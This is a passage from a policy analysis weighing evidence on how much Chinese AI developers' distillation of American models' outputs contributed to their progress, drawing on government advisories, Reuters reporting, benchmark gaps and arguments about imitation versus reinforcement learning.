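In her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026), Toner, a former OpenAI board member who leads a policy research centre at Georgetown University, saw strong evidence that Chinese companies were using the outputs of American models. She wrote that public information left it unclear how much this helped them, but she thought it unlikely to be the main reason Chinese developers could follow so closely.

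The White House issued a memorandum the next day, 23 April, accusing entities "principally based in China" of industrial-scale copying. It named no companies (Defense One, 2026). OpenAI had named DeepSeek in a February letter to Congress, reporting evidence that DeepSeek was still trying to distil the models of OpenAI and other American laboratories.

In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI went much further in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). Their advisory names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and calls distillation the "core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. The agencies infer this from the scale and sophistication of the copying. They also claim much shorter development times and lower costs, but give no figures.

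Some of the advisory's details are hard to reconcile with release dates. It says DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. But R1 came out in January 2025, GPT-5 that August and Sonnet 4.5 that September. DeepSeek could have used them for later versions of its models, but not for the original R1. The advisory also lists GPT-oss-20b among the models whose outputs Moonshot trained on. OpenAI released that model under a permissive licence, so training on its outputs would normally count as authorised under the Forum's definition.

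Another disputed case is Moonshot's Kimi K3, which the agencies say trained on "significant" data from Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 launched only 37 days before K3, according to scaling01 in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, so it can't have shaped most of K3's development. It could still have been used in a late round of fine-tuning, since the student models in s1 trained in under half an hour. Lambert concludes in a later post, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, that Fable 5 probably had no impact as a teacher.

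Benchmarks don't show how much copying contributed either. SCSP plots the gap between the best American and Chinese models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 tests. The gap shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. So most of the catching up happened before the copying that Anthropic and the agencies describe in detail, and the gap widened during a year in which they report a lot of it. This is weak evidence against a large contribution from copying, because earlier copying may have gone unreported, and the gap might have grown more without copying. SCSP also cautions that convergence doesn't establish causation.

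CNAS argues that well-funded companies in a fierce market would be making a "remarkable strategic error" if copying weren't worthwhile. That is persuasive up to a point, but a company could buy Claude's answers simply because they cost less than an expert's, even if the expert's would have worked just as well. CNAS also points to China's relatively undeveloped industry for expert-written training data, which might mean that developers there depend on American models or merely that they haven't needed such an industry yet.

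Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other records, and found the most direct evidence of use in developers' and researchers' own documents (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026). In one case, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had GPT-4o mini translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material for smaller Qwen models in languages other than Chinese.

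These admissions are better evidence than an accuser's claim, but they describe particular research projects and are weak evidence about the companies' best models. Reuters reported only conflicting opinions on how much distillation contributed to those models. A US official said Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason for the narrowing gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

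### Replies and other explanations

The Chinese embassy called the White House's accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. Chinese officials responded more mildly at a meeting in July, defending distillation as a standard technique and saying they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, according to Reuters. By September, China was threatening countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain its models, as Martindale (2026) reported in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*. In these replies, Chinese officials disputed whether the copying happened or was wrong, but not how much it helped.

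In its paper on R1, DeepSeek says it didn't intentionally include synthetic data from OpenAI in the last phase of its base model's pretraining. It also acknowledges that some of the web pages it collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have learned from them indirectly. If so, even DeepSeek would struggle to train a version that learned nothing from OpenAI's models.

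People who train models make the strongest technical case that imitation contributes little. A researcher at the American company Zyphra argues in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) that copied outputs mainly give a model a starting point, and that the big gains come from reinforcement learning on its own attempts. The quality of the practice problems and automatic checking, which a developer must build for itself, usually limits that stage. Lambert agrees that copied outputs matter most early in post-training, especially when a developer enters a new field, and that their share has fallen as reinforcement learning has grown. Both have a stake in the debate, since Zyphra distils from other companies' models and Lambert's group trains on synthetic data.

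Their account of where the gains occur is plausible, but it doesn't measure imitation's contribution as defined above. Reinforcement learning can build only on successes a model already produces, so a small early gain may make a much larger later one possible. In both columns of the invented example below, imitation adds 15 points and reinforcement learning then adds 45.

| Score | Reinforcement learning works well alone | Reinforcement learning needs the starting point |
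|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10 | 10 |
| After imitation | 25 | 25 |
| After imitation, then reinforcement learning | 70 | 70 |
| After reinforcement learning alone | 65 | 30 |
| Contribution of imitation | 5 | 40 |

DeepSeek's results suggest that a strong base model needs little imitation to reason well. On AIME 2024, a maths competition, reinforcement learning without worked solutions took DeepSeek's large base model almost as far as the finished R1, which did use written examples. The much smaller Qwen2.5-32B gained far more from imitating R1 than from reinforcement learning. Competition maths is unusually easy to check, so these results may not carry over to long software projects or customer service.

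Cutting off access would be a rough natural experiment. The Zyphra researcher doesn't expect it to hamper Chinese laboratories much. After visiting several of them, Kevin Xu predicted in Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* that some would have a temporary setback, and that independent laboratories would suffer more than large technology companies. If the US official is right about the main reason for China's progress, the slowdown should be large. But the result would be hard to interpret, because Washington announced further limits on China's access to chips in November, and those could also slow progress.

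### What a strong base model protects now

The 2023 Berkeley argument that owning the best base model protects a company from imitators depended on those imitators having weak base models. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot now pretrain strong base models of their own, so training them on a good set of answers can bring out much more ability than it could from LLaMA.

The April memorandum still takes something like the older view. According to the passage Lebovic (2026) quotes in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, unauthorised copies "do not replicate the full performance of the original" but appear comparable on selected benchmarks. Lebovic replies that this was true until a few months earlier but no longer always holds, citing the cybersecurity abilities of Z.AI's GLM 5.1. Similarly, Lambert notes that a version of Claude Sonnet once led Anthropic's larger Opus,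 which he attributes largely to good internal distillation. A student model that adds its own training can match or outperform its teacher.

When rivals have comparable base models, more of a company's advantage comes from its post-training, and its model's outputs expose some of that work to every customer. This is partly why leading companies now hide reasoning traces. They can also keep their best models for internal use, but then they can't sell access.

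A leading developer whose model is imitated still has its compute, reinforcement-learning systems and head start. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. An imitator also can't collect a model's answers until the model is released.

American developers now train on outputs from Chinese models as well. Thinking Machines pretrained its Inkling model independently, then used outputs from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to start its fine-tuning, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. Kimi's licence allowed this, while OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their outputs to train competing models. If Kimi was trained on Claude's outputs, as Anthropic alleges of Moonshot's models, some of Claude's abilities could have reached Inkling without Thinking Machines querying Claude.
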